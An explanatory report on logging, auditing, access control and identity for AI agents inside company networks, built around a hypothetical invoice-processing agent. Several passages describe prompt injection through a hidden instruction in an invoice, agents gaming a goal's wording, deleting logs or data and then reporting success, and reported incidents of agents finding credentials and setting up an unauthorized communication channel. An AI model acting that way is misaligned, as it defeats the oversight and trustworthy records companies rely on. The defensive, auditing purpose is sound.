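# Auditing and monitoring AI systems inside business networks: records, limits on action and access to data

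## How AI systems work inside a company's network

Companies mostly use artificial intelligence (AI) through large language models, programs that take in text and write a continuation of it. A model on its own can only produce text, but once other software connects it to files, mailboxes and business applications, its output can open a document, change a record or start a payment. As with staff and ordinary programs, the company then needs to know what the model did, on whose authority, and whether anyone would have noticed if it had done something else.

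An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps through software tools, with limited human supervision. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US standards agency NIST, uses much the same definition. It sensibly excludes systems that only look things up and answer, though many workplaces run both kinds.

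### Three kinds of workplace AI

The chat assistant answers questions from company files. When an employee asks about the travel allowance for Germany, the software searches the staff handbook and adds the relevant passages to the question, and the model writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Such an assistant changes nothing, so the main worry is that an answer contains something the employee had no right to read. However, a chat assistant can easily become an agent, for example by gaining the ability to send calendar invitations. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both added ready-made calendar tools to their chat products during 2025.

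A coding agent on a developer's machine reads source code, edits files and runs commands, often with whatever access the developer has. The developer can make it ask permission before each step or let it take many steps from a single prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, skips permission requests when run with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag.

Other agents form part of a business process. They usually run on a server, start when an email arrives or at a scheduled time, and work through the company's own applications. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in real use, including one that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians and another that helps sales staff with customer care. Fifteen of the 20 agents could work without anyone waiting for the answer, and some handled requests in hourly or overnight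 batches, so there may be nobody watching while such an agent works.

### How many companies use them

Official statistics cover AI in general fairly well but hardly cover agents. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American firms used AI between December 2025 and early May 2026. Large firms use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts use at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, but only 18% used large language models, and only one in ten of the AI users described their use as extensive. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports higher use, at 61% of service firms and 51%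 of manufacturers in its region. Much of the variation probably arises because the surveys have different respondents and define AI use differently.

The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that 16% of businesses used AI and that 7% of those, or about 1% of all businesses, used agentic AI. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, so the figures are old for this field. Interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology, an approach that does not capture AI that staff use without approval, according to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research Report*, the technology ministry's account of the method. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) has a category for "virtual agents or chat bots" but none for agents that act on their own.

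Pan and colleagues' survey gives a better idea of what deployed agents look like. Among the systems in production or pilot use, technology, finance and corporate services were the most common fields, and 52% mainly served the company's own employees. Several teams said they had started internally because mistakes there were less serious. But the respondents came largely through the researchers' own events and professional networks, so the survey can't be used to estimate how common agents are. The available evidence roughly supports saying that a small minority of firms used agents in early 2025, and presumably more do now.

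### One task, step by step

At a hypothetical wholesaler, suppliers send their invoices to a shared mailbox. An AI agent reads the mailbox, looks up each supplier in the company's supplier register and drafts a payment in the accounting system. A clerk approves or rejects each draft, and the agent has no permission to release money. The New York Fed mentions a firm with a similar arrangement, which uses AI for accounts payable and receivable and has a human check the work.

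One morning the clerk asks the agent to process the invoices that came in overnight. The following then happens.

1. **Request.** The agent software adds its standing instructions to the clerk's sentence, along with a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a set of blanks to fill in. All of this goes to the model as text.
2. **Plan.** The model writes out what it will do: find the new messages, read the invoices, check the suppliers, draft the payments. Nothing has happened yet outside the model.
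3. **Tool call.** The model writes a structured request, naming the tool `search_mailbox` and filling in the folder and the date.
4. **Credential.** The agent software attaches proof of identity to the request, typically a short-lived token from the identity provider, the company's central login service. The token may belong to the agent or, in some set-ups, to the employee who asked.
5. **Answer.** The mail server checks the token and returns three messages.
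6. **Feedback.** The agent software adds the messages to the model's input, and the model chooses its next call.

The cycle then repeats. For each invoice, the agent opens the attachment, looks up the supplier, checks whether the company has already paid, and drafts a payment. For three invoices, the agent makes a total of 13 tool calls in response to the clerk's one-sentence request.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) define a tool call as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or act on information. Looking up a supplier and drafting a payment are therefore both tool calls. In their phrase, "the model proposes", and the surrounding system must decide whether to allow the call. They assume that models are too unreliable to grant their own permissions, not that they are malicious.

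Many agents connect to tools and data sources through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools in a form any compatible agent can use. The wholesaler might run one for its mailbox and another for its accounting system. MCP handles permissions through OAuth, an older standard for issuing access tokens.

Many MCP servers are public, so they also offer a rough view of what people want agents to do. Stein collected 177,436 tools and sorted them by whether they read, reason or act. Tools that act, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software work accounted for about 90% of server downloads, while finance stood out among high-stakes occupations for its number of action tools. However, downloads measure installations rather than use, and the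 count misses connectors built into chat products, so the figures may largely reflect developers trying things out.

### Where the company can record or refuse

The invoice run passes through six places where the company could keep a record or block a step. Each has a blind spot.

| Place | What it can record | What it can refuse | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interface | The clerk's request and later approval | A request from someone with no right to use the agent | Everything in between |
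| Agent software | Prompts, model output, tool calls and results | A call to a tool outside its list | What happens inside the receiving systems |
| Gateway, a relay for tool calls | The tool, the details filled in, the account and the result | A call that breaks a written rule, such as a draft above £10,000 | Calls that take another route |
| Identity provider | Each token, and the account it went to | A token for a suspended account | What the agent does with the token |
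| Receiving system | Messages opened and drafts created | An action outside the account's permissions | The request behind the action |
| Network | Which machine contacted which address, and when | A connection to an unapproved address | Encrypted content, and work within one machine |

The gateway is the natural place for an enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call under a written policy. It works only if the calls go through the gateway. A coding agent that runs a command on a laptop may bypass it, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts warn in joint guidance that tools can operate outside the boundary a company monitors.

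The agent software can record the most about how a draft came about, but only the accounting system can confirm that the draft exists. A company that wants to know both why the agent acted and what it changed therefore needs records from at least two places and a way to match them.

### Recording, monitoring, auditing and access control

People use these words loosely, and a company can be good at one of them and poor at the rest.

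Recording means logging who or what took an action, what it was, what it affected, when it happened, under whose authority and with what result. Investigators have little evidence without these records, but the records don't prevent actions by themselves. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, said in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that OpenAI had all the logs of its agents' recent break-ins and still did not catch them. An agent's own summary is not a good record either. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber told ITPro that agents sometimes do something nobody intended, such as deleting data, and then report that the task went fine.

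Monitoring means watching activity as it happens, or soon after, to raise alarms or step in. At the wholesaler, it could flag an unusual draft before the clerk approves it. Someone has to define what counts as unusual first, and agents can work faster than people can watch.

In an audit, someone independent of the people being checked verifies after the fact that controls exist and worked. An auditor could establish whether a clerk approved every payment made over the past six months, but the audit will not recover a payment that went to a fraudster.

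Access control sets in advance what an account may do. Surapani and colleagues distinguish it from authentication and authorization, which people often confuse with it. Authentication establishes who is asking, authorization determines whether policy allows a particular action, and access control is the mechanism that expresses and enforces that decision. It can keep the invoice agent out of the payroll, but it cannot prevent the agent from drafting a wrong payment, because drafting payments is the agent's job.

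### Three ways an agent goes wrong

Suppose the accounting system shows a draft payment to a bank account that does not belong to the supplier.

The agent may have made a mistake or overstepped. For example, it may have failed to find the supplier in the register and used the account number printed on the invoice to finish the task. Language models make mistakes, and agents also find shortcuts that meet the wording of a goal but not its intent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent told to maximise a server's uptime that switches off security updates to avoid restarts.

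An outsider can also steer an AI system through prompt injection, which is text hidden in a document, message or web page that the system reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. An invoice might contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, to use a new account number. A clerk would see a familiar supplier and a plausible amount. The attack is possible because the model receives the company's instructions and the stranger's document as one stream of text. Surapani and colleagues point out that attackers can reach an agent through an inbox it has permission to read. The agent cannot avoid this channel because its job is to read strangers' emails.

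An employee can also misuse the agent, for example by asking it to process a made-up invoice payable to themselves. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the request came from outside the privileged IT group. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its wide powers for somebody who lacks them.

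In all three cases, the accounting system logs a valid draft from the agent's usual account. But the company's response should depend on the case, ranging from correcting an instruction to calling the police.

### Why ordinary software logs fall short

A conventional payment program runs the same code for every invoice. If its log shows a draft at 09:14, a programmer can read the code and work out which steps came before. Surapani and colleagues contrast agents with service accounts, the logins that companies give to programs. An ordinary service account runs a stable program against known systems, whereas an agent chooses its tools as it runs and lets untrusted results influence what it does next. A programmer learns much less from reading an agent's code, because the code mostly gets the next step from the model and carries it out.

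Running the task again may not help either. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the same prompt can lead to different actions because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding text and data change from one run to the next.

The evidence is also split between logs. The accounting log shows that the invoice agent drafted a £4,180 payment to a supplier at 09:14, and the mail server's log shows that the same account opened three messages at 09:12. Neither log shows who requested the payment, or whether the account number came from the register or the invoice. An investigator could guess from the times when there is one agent and three messages, but guessing gets much harder when forty runs are going at once and some are handing work to other agents.

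Reviewing log entries one by one can also mislead, because steps that the company permits separately may combine into something it would never permit. For example, an agent that is allowed to read confidential price lists and to send email could leak the price lists.

Storing everything is only a partial solution, because long chains of model output and background text produce very large logs. Much of this material is repetitive and loosely structured, so useful entries become hard to find.

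The length of these chains in practice is less clear. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, so the wholesaler's 13 calls would be longer than most. Those answers date from 2025, and companies may have since let agents run for more steps on their own.

Some practitioners think the novelty of AI agents is overstated. Daniel Card, a security consultant, told ITPro that agents are basically computer programs, and that a company can observe, detect or block everything a program does. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise wants companies to handle AI within their existing security frameworks. This seems right for single events, since business systems have for decades logged actions such as opening a message or drafting a payment. But those logs usually don't link 13 such events to the one sentence from a clerk that prompted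 them.

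## What existing IT security auditing offers as a model

Companies already audit their employees and software, and they can adapt those practices to AI. The fullest public description of them is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020). It catalogues controls, which are safeguards an organisation puts in place and can later show to an auditor. US federal agencies have to use the catalogue, and many private companies borrow from it.

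### The audit controls in SP 800-53

One family of controls deals with audit records. FedRAMP, the US government programme that clears cloud services for federal use, sets out the current text in *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, which has 56 controls and enhancements. The wording is general, and most controls contain blanks that each organisation fills in.

| Control | What it requires | What the company decides |
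|---|---|---|
| AU-2, event logging | Choose which types of event to log and explain why they are adequate for investigating incidents | The events, and how often to revisit the choice |
| AU-3, content | Each entry establishes what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who or what was involved | Any extra fields |
| AU-6, review | Look through the records for inappropriate or unusual activity and report it | How often, what counts as unusual, who receives the report |
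| AU-9, protection | Prevent unauthorized reading, changing or deleting of logs, and raise an alert on detecting it | Who receives the alert |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Keep irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for them, did something | Which actions |
| AU-11, retention | Keep records long enough for investigations and legal duties | How long |
| AU-14, session audit | Be able to record or watch a user's whole session | Whose sessions, and in what circumstances |

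The most useful part of AU-2 for AI is probably the requirement to explain the choice of events to log. By that standard, the wholesaler's log of payment drafts is inadequate because it doesn't show where the agent got the bank details. The discussion of AU-2 in SP 800-53 suggests that companies also consider related events, such as the steps in a transaction that runs across several systems. An agent's tool calls fit that description well, though the control doesn't require a company to log each one.

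AU-3 does not list the authority behind an action, which matters a great deal when an agent acts for someone else. A company can add a field for it.

AU-9 exists because people who misuse a system often try to edit the log afterwards. Its enhancements include storing logs on a physically separate system, protecting them with cryptography and letting only some administrators manage them. A related control, AU-5, requires an alert when logging fails. Without one, a company may discover the gap only when it needs the missing records.

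Non-repudiation means that someone cannot credibly deny an action later. FedRAMP requires it only in its most demanding class, where it covers at least adding, changing, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. For the wholesaler, this would mean evidence that ties each payment approval to one clerk. The evidence would be worthless if the clerks shared a login. The control extends to a "process acting on behalf of an individual", so the catalogue's wording already covers an AI agent.

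Session recording is the closest existing practice to keeping a full record of an agent's run. Companies use it mainly for administrators, who can change almost anything, including the logs. The recording shows everything an administrator typed and saw, so a reviewer can follow the order of the work and often guess its purpose. It also captures a lot of sensitive material, and AU-14 calls for companies to involve lawyers. None of FedRAMP's three classes includes AU-14, so even a cloud service cleared for sensitive federal work may not have session recording.

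### Managing logs and keeping them

The catalogue covers which records a company needs, and a separate NIST guide from 2006, SP 800-92, explains how to manage them. NIST defines log management as generating, transmitting, storing, accessing and disposing of log data. According to NIST's *Log Management* (2021, last updated November 2025), the agency was still reviewing public comments on a draft revision of the guide. The draft covers only planning, not how to set up the technology or use the data.

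AU-11 leaves the retention period blank, so a company has to find a number elsewhere. One source is the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). Its Requirement 10.5.1 is to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with at least the latest three months immediately available for analysis. The stated reason is that break-ins often go unnoticed for a long time. The Council still described this version, 4.0.1, as current in June 2026.

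The rule applies to companies that handle payment card data. The wholesaler pays its suppliers by bank transfer, so it may not have to follow the rule for these logs, but a year seems a sensible minimum anyway. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a break-in by its Gemini model. A company affected by the Gemini incident would have needed logs from before the three-month window.

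PCI DSS solves only part of the retention problem for AI, however. It requires logs to record the user, the type of event, the time, whether the event succeeded, its origin and the affected data or system, but not prompts or model output. A company could therefore keep compliant logs for a year and still have deleted the conversation that explains the logged events.

### Access reviews and separation of duties

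Logs record what people did with their access, and access reviews check whether they should have it. PCI DSS requires a review of all user accounts at least every six months. The reviewer compares each account's access with the person's job, corrects anything inappropriate and gets management to confirm the result. This catches, for example, an employee who moved from accounting to sales and can still approve payments.

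The company decides how often to review application accounts, based on a documented risk analysis. This rule would presumably cover an invoice agent with its own account. If the agent uses a clerk's login instead, the six-monthly review applies, but the reviewer sees only the clerk's account and access, and may not learn that an agent is using them.

Separation of duties is the rule that nobody should control a sensitive process from beginning to end. Control AC-5 in SP 800-53 requires an organisation to identify the duties that need separating and to set access rights to match. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* includes a stricter enhancement, dual authorization, which requires two approvals for certain actions. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's guidance, people who administer access should not also administer audit functions.

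The wholesaler separates drafting from approval by having the agent draft payments and a clerk approve them. It should also separate approval from maintaining the agent. A clerk who can edit the agent's standing instructions could have it draft payments to a friend's company and then approve them, and the log would show the drafting and the approval under two different accounts.

### How an auditor tests a control

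An auditor first checks a control's design, meaning whether it would work if everyone followed it, and then checks whether it did work over a period. PCI DSS illustrates both checks in the test procedures it prints beside each requirement. For log retention, the assessor reads the company's policy to check that it specifies 12 months, inspects the settings and the logs to confirm that 12 months of entries exist, and watches staff retrieve the most recent three months. A company would pass the policy check but fail the others if its policy was sound but a full disk had kept it from storing the logs.

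SOC 2 reports, which accountants write under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, come in two types. A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on the design of a company's controls on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions. Type II is much stronger evidence because a company can put its controls in order just for the date of a Type I report.

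Most SOC 2 reports are about service providers, whose customers want assurance without sending in their own auditors. The wholesaler would therefore more likely read its AI vendor's report than commission one. It should look for the list of controls that the vendor assumes its customers operate. If that list includes removing the accounts of departed staff, for example, the auditor has not tested whether the wholesaler does so.

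The wholesaler's internal auditor can use the same method to test the control requiring a clerk to approve every payment. To test the design, the auditor would confirm that the accounting system prevents the agent's account from releasing money, and that no other route to the bank exists. To test operation, the auditor would select payments from the past six months and look for the clerk's approval of each one.

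### What a clean sample proves

Auditors rarely check everything by hand. They take a sample, and the arithmetic for a sample without failures is short. Suppose a fraction *p* of all payments went out without a proper approval. The chance that one randomly chosen payment is fine is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* of them are all fine is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

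(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of samples, so an auditor can rule it out with 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

Suppose the wholesaler made 6,000 payments over six months.

| Payments checked, all properly approved | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Unapproved payments this allows among 6,000 |
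|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 680 |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 290 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 180 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 60 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could easily be zero. Still, a clean sample of 25 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it is compatible with hundreds of unapproved payments. If the auditor finds a failure, the limit rises, to about 7.7% for one failure in 60.

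Sampling is also bad at finding rare events. If a fraudster got one altered invoice through, a random sample of 60 payments would have a 1% chance of including it. A sample can show that a control works most of the time, which is often what an auditor needs to know, but one missed approval may cost a large sum.

Testing every case is better when the evidence is already in the logs and a program can judge it. For payment approvals, the program would start from the bank statement and look for the matching approval in the accounting system. It would then check four things:

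- The approver was a clerk with the right to approve, and not the agent's own account.
- The approval came before the release.
- The approved amount matches the amount paid.
- The approved bank account matches the account that received the money.

It is important that the program starts from the bank statement, because starting from the approval log would miss any payment that had no approval. A computer can easily make six thousand comparisons, and the result is a list of exceptions instead of a bound.

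But even a complete test shows only that somebody clicked "approve", not that the clerk compared the bank details with the supplier register. To check that, the auditor would have to redo the clerk's comparison on a sample of payments, and the arithmetic above applies again. So it is reasonable to test all the facts in the log but only a sample of the judgements.

### What carries over to AI

Much of IT security auditing works for AI with little change. In *COSAiS Use Cases*, NIST describes its existing controls as a common technical foundation for managing risks to AI, with methods similar to those for other software. Practitioners seem to agree. Several in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* recommend logs, an inventory and least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. Ben Beath of Avanade, a Microsoft partner, will not let an agent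 go live without a named person to contact if it breaks, but he finds that the question of who that person is often "has no real answer".

The payment card industry has reached similar conclusions. In October 2026 the PCI Security Standards Council published advice on AI, which Help Net Security summarises in *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions involving cardholder data* (2026). The council recommends that a suitable person formally accept responsibility for the AI system's output, and that the controls restricting the system's access be independent of the AI. Where an agent can read unencrypted card data, a human should explicitly approve any action involving that data. The advice is voluntary, and existing PCI requirements take precedence over it.

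Auditors' usual method of testing automated controls also remains useful. Because a conventional program handles every case of the same kind alike, an auditor can often test one example and then confirm that nobody has changed the program. This works for the accounting system's rule that the agent's account cannot release money, and it would work equally well for a gateway that blocks drafts above £10,000. It does not work for the model's own decision that an invoice looks genuine, so a company that wants cheap and convincing audits has good reason to put its important limits in ordinary code, outside the model.

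### Where the assumptions fail

Traditional auditing assumes that each account belongs to a person whose behaviour is fairly stable. Access reviews follow events such as that person joining, changing jobs or leaving. An agent's behaviour can change without any such event, for instance when the vendor replaces the model or somebody rewrites the agent's instructions. Its account and permissions stay the same, so a reviewer who compares only those with the previous review would see no change. The new PCI advice recommends continuing to monitor and revalidate AI systems after deployment to detect changes in behaviour.

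Separation of duties has a related weakness. It works on people because a fraudster has to persuade or deceive a second person, who may have different information and has a job to lose. If the wholesaler replaced its clerk with a second agent, the log would still show a drafter and an approver. But if both agents ran on the same model and read the same invoice, the same hidden instruction might well work on both. The PCI advice recommends dividing certain workflows among agents with different permissions. This usefully limits the damage any one agent can do, but it shouldn't count as an independent check. A human approver doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the same advice warns that reviewers who trust AI output too much overlook mistakes.

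IT security auditing also assumes that a system behaves the same way each time. An AI agent may handle the same invoice differently a second time, so one successful walk-through proves very little about its judgement. AI incidents are hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a news report on a NIST workshop.

The period a sample covers also matters more when the model changes. Suppose the auditor samples 60 invoices spread evenly over six months to check whether the agent read the bank details correctly, and finds no errors. The 4.9% bound is valid for the six months as a whole. But if the vendor changed the model after month four, only about 20 of the invoices came from the new one, and the bound for the model the wholesaler now uses is about 14%. The auditor should draw a new sample after each important change, so the company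 must record when these changes happen.

Auditors have also been able to assume that a single log entry is usually clear on its own, but an agent's tool call can look normal even when something the agent read several steps earlier has caused an error. ExecutiveGov reports that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection and unauthorized agent actions. Workshop participants wanted additional records of the steps between the request and the action, which they called the reasoning layer.

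SP 800-53 contains part of a remedy. Its enhancements include correlating records from different stores and compiling one system-wide audit trail in time order, but time order alone does not link each action to the request that prompted it.

TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* quotes Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who predicts that at least 80% of unauthorized AI transactions will come from misguided AI behaviour and breaches of the company's own policies, such as oversharing information, rather than from malicious attacks. The article gives no data to support this forecast. But if he is even roughly right, auditors who look mainly for failed logins and unfamiliar addresses will miss most of these transactions, because the agent will have used valid access from its usual address.

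Finally, companies have usually held their own records, or at least known where they were. ExecutiveGov notes that with AI, model providers, resellers and cloud companies may control the technical records. According to the Mitiga executive in TechRadar, when a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor keeps the record of the agent's steps, while the customer has the logs of the systems it acted on. The wholesaler could then prove that a draft appeared at 09:14 but would have to ask the vendor why it appeared.

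This failure is the easiest to prevent, because it is largely a matter of contracts. Workshop participants called for audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to provide evidence. The wholesaler's contract would also cover how long the vendor keeps records of the agent's steps, and how quickly and in what format it hands them over. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get all this. If so, it should probably keep its own copy of every tool call and result from the start, or choose another product.

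### How far official guidance has got

NIST is adapting its catalogue through overlays. An overlay is a version of the controls for a particular kind of system, with some controls selected, others modified and the blanks filled in. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing five overlays: one each for single agents, several agents working together, assistants based on language models, AI that makes predictions, and AI developers.

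NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October 2026, offers only the concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, which the agency released in January. It has no overlay for agents. The update mostly announced the project's change of name from COSAiS, since federal agencies now have to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, a company that applies SP 800-53 to an agent has to decide for itself how to adapt the controls.

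Work on incidents and logging is at an even earlier stage. NIST Internal Report 8621 summarises a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its incident response guide. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI. A possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, which would include an agent paying the wrong supplier even though nobody had attacked it.

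NIST will also examine whether SP 800-92 needs changes or additions for AI, for example on events in a model's life cycle and forensic evidence. Participants noticed that investigators want companies to preserve prompts, outputs and records of tool use, which may contain information the companies are supposed to protect. Any such guidance will have to settle this conflict. The plan has no deadlines, and the existing revision of SP 800-92 was still unfinished in late 2025, so it would be unwise to wait for the AI material.

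The PCI Security Standards Council also invited suggestions related to AI when it collected comments on PCI DSS in June and July 2026, as a first step towards the next version. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has gone further on auditing. Its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* gives procedures for auditing companies that buy AI services. One of these is to confirm that the company's procurement policies contain audit requirements for vendors. This check is modest, but it addresses the problem of records held elsewhere, and auditors can use it today.

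### What a certificate shows

Vendors may also offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. An outside body checks, for example, that the organisation assesses the risks of its AI, carries out internal audits and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate has some value because a certified company should at least be able to name the person responsible for an agent and produce a risk assessment for that agent.

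The certificate does not show that a particular agent behaved properly. The auditors examine the organisation's processes and some evidence that people follow them, but not the agent's tool calls. The standard's list of controls includes event logs, but an organisation may leave out a control if it can justify the omission. The certificate also has a stated scope. A vendor's certificate may cover how the vendor develops its model but not the product the wholesaler is buying, and it will not cover the wholesaler's own permissions and approvals. A buyer should therefore ask for the scope and for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the organisation adopted.

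*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Their promise to the White House covers their own controls, not their customers'.

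## Finding every AI system and giving it an identity

A company cannot log or restrict an agent it doesn't know about, so it first needs a current inventory of its AI systems and who is responsible for each. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's workshop report stresses detailed records of models, data sources, agents, infrastructure, identities and outside suppliers. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar asks only for each agent's owner, its access and the model it runs on. The shorter list is probably the better start because it is easier to keep current. It should also include the account each agent uses, because otherwise nobody can match the list to the logs.

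The entry for the wholesaler's invoice agent might name the finance manager as owner, give the model's version and the agent's account, and list the mailbox, the supplier register and the accounting system.

Auditors also depend on the inventory, because if they draw their sample from it, they will miss any agent that isn't listed. They should therefore start from another source, such as the login system's records, and check that each AI system found there is in the inventory.

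### Five places to look

No single source covers everything, so the company has to combine several.

| Source | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Computers that contact known AI services | Phones on mobile data, models running on a laptop, and AI inside a product whose vendor calls the model from its own servers |
| Sign-in records | AI products that staff open through the company login | Personal accounts, and programs that connect with a key |
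| Permissions granted by employees | Outside apps that an employee has allowed to read mail, files or calendars | Text that staff paste in, and agents working in a browser where the employee is already logged in |
| Device scans | AI programs, browser extensions and MCP servers on company machines | Personal devices, and agents that run at a vendor |
| Purchasing data | Subscriptions and usage charges | Free tools, tools that staff pay for themselves, and AI features added to software the company already had |

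The permission records are easy to overlook. An employee who connects an AI note-taker to a work calendar approves the connection with one click, which creates an OAuth grant that often lasts until someone removes it. The calendar system lists each grant with its app, employee and permissions. The Mitiga executive complains that official US guidance from October on AI incidents covers monitoring of models, agent software, machines and networks but omits grants and tokens, which are how a deployed agent acts. The omission is understandable because the guidance is mainly for AI developers, but grants and tokens are probably the best source for a company looking for AI that can change things, since most agents need one or the other to do anything in its systems.

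Agents that operate a screen are the main exception. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) warn in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that these agents bypass all the authorization controls built around APIs, the interfaces through which programs normally connect. If an agent uses an employee's open browser session, the calendar system can identify only the employee, although a device scan may find the agent's software.

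Mismatches between the sources are useful leads. A monthly charge from an AI company with no matching sign-ins may mean that a team is using a shared key, and sign-ins without a charge may point to a free plan.

An inventory also goes out of date. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports the ways this happens, as listed by the Kantara Initiative, an industry association for digital identity. Identities outlive the agents they belonged to, unused credentials keep working, and an agent gains new abilities while its level of trust stays the same. Some agents exist for only seconds, and anyone can copy them in large numbers, so it seems sensible to list each kind of agent and its owner in the inventory and record individual copies in the logs.

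Forgotten credentials are a danger. Biometric Update reports that during security tests, OpenAI's agents found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and passed access information to one another. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorized communication channel and around 700 of them took part in the attack that followed.

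### AI that staff use without approval

The hardest systems to list are those that employees bring in themselves, often called shadow AI. Recent surveys consistently show that shadow AI is common, but their estimates of how common vary.

Deloitte UK found that 63% of British workers had used generative AI for work and that 31% used it without their employer's knowledge, according to ITPro's *Workers are so keen on using AI at work*. ITPro does not make clear whether the 31% refers to all workers or only to those who use AI. If it refers only to AI users, the share of all workers would be about 20%. Deloitte also found that 17% had paid for at least one AI tool themselves, spending £958 million in total. An inventory based on a company's purchasing data would miss these tools.

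Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed 1,005 American workers at companies with at least 500 employees. According to Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI*, half had ignored their workplace's AI restrictions, and 26% had used a personal device or account to reach a tool their employer restricts. Device scans would miss the personal devices, and sign-in records would miss the personal accounts.

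Two other figures are higher. Microsoft found that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, according to *What employee adoption of Shadow AI is telling the enterprise*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the AI vendor Kore.ai. Hale (2026) reports in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* that half of workers use unapproved tools every month, a figure that apparently comes from a survey by the office equipment company Ricoh.

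These numbers measure different things. "Ever used" gives a higher figure than "uses every month", and an employer may know about a tool without having approved it. Most of the companies behind the surveys also sell AI products or advice, so they benefit if the problem looks large. But some workers presumably don't admit to breaking the rules, even in a survey. Any company of moderate size should probably expect to have shadow AI.

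Most of this use is probably chat. The most common uses in Deloitte's survey were searching for information, drafting emails and writing summaries. None of these figures counts agents separately. However, 31% of Zapier's respondents said they enter login credentials or API keys into AI, and a tool that has an employee's password and a way to connect can act as that employee.

Even with all five sources, a company won't find an employee who types customer names into a free chatbot on their own phone. The company has to ask staff, who will answer honestly only if they don't expect punishment. Faster approval of AI tools should also help, since 39% of the people in Zapier's survey who used personal AI accounts for work said getting an employer's tool was too difficult or slow.

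### Four ways for an agent to log in

Once a company finds an agent, it has to decide whose name the agent works under. Suppose the wholesaler lets the invoice agent correct entries in the supplier register. At 09:14, during a run that the clerk T. Barrow started, the agent replaces the bank account number of supplier 2207. The register's log entry depends on how the agent logged in.

| Arrangement | Log entry | What remains unclear |
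|---|---|---|
| The employee's login | `09:14 t.barrow changed bank details, supplier 2207` | Whether Barrow or an agent made the change |
| A shared service account | `09:14 svc-finance changed bank details, supplier 2207` | Which program made the change, and for whom |
| The agent's own identity | `09:14 invoice-agent changed bank details, supplier 2207` | Who, if anyone, had asked the agent to work |
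| The agent's own identity, on behalf of a person | `09:14 invoice-agent for t.barrow changed bank details, supplier 2207` | Whether Barrow asked for this change |

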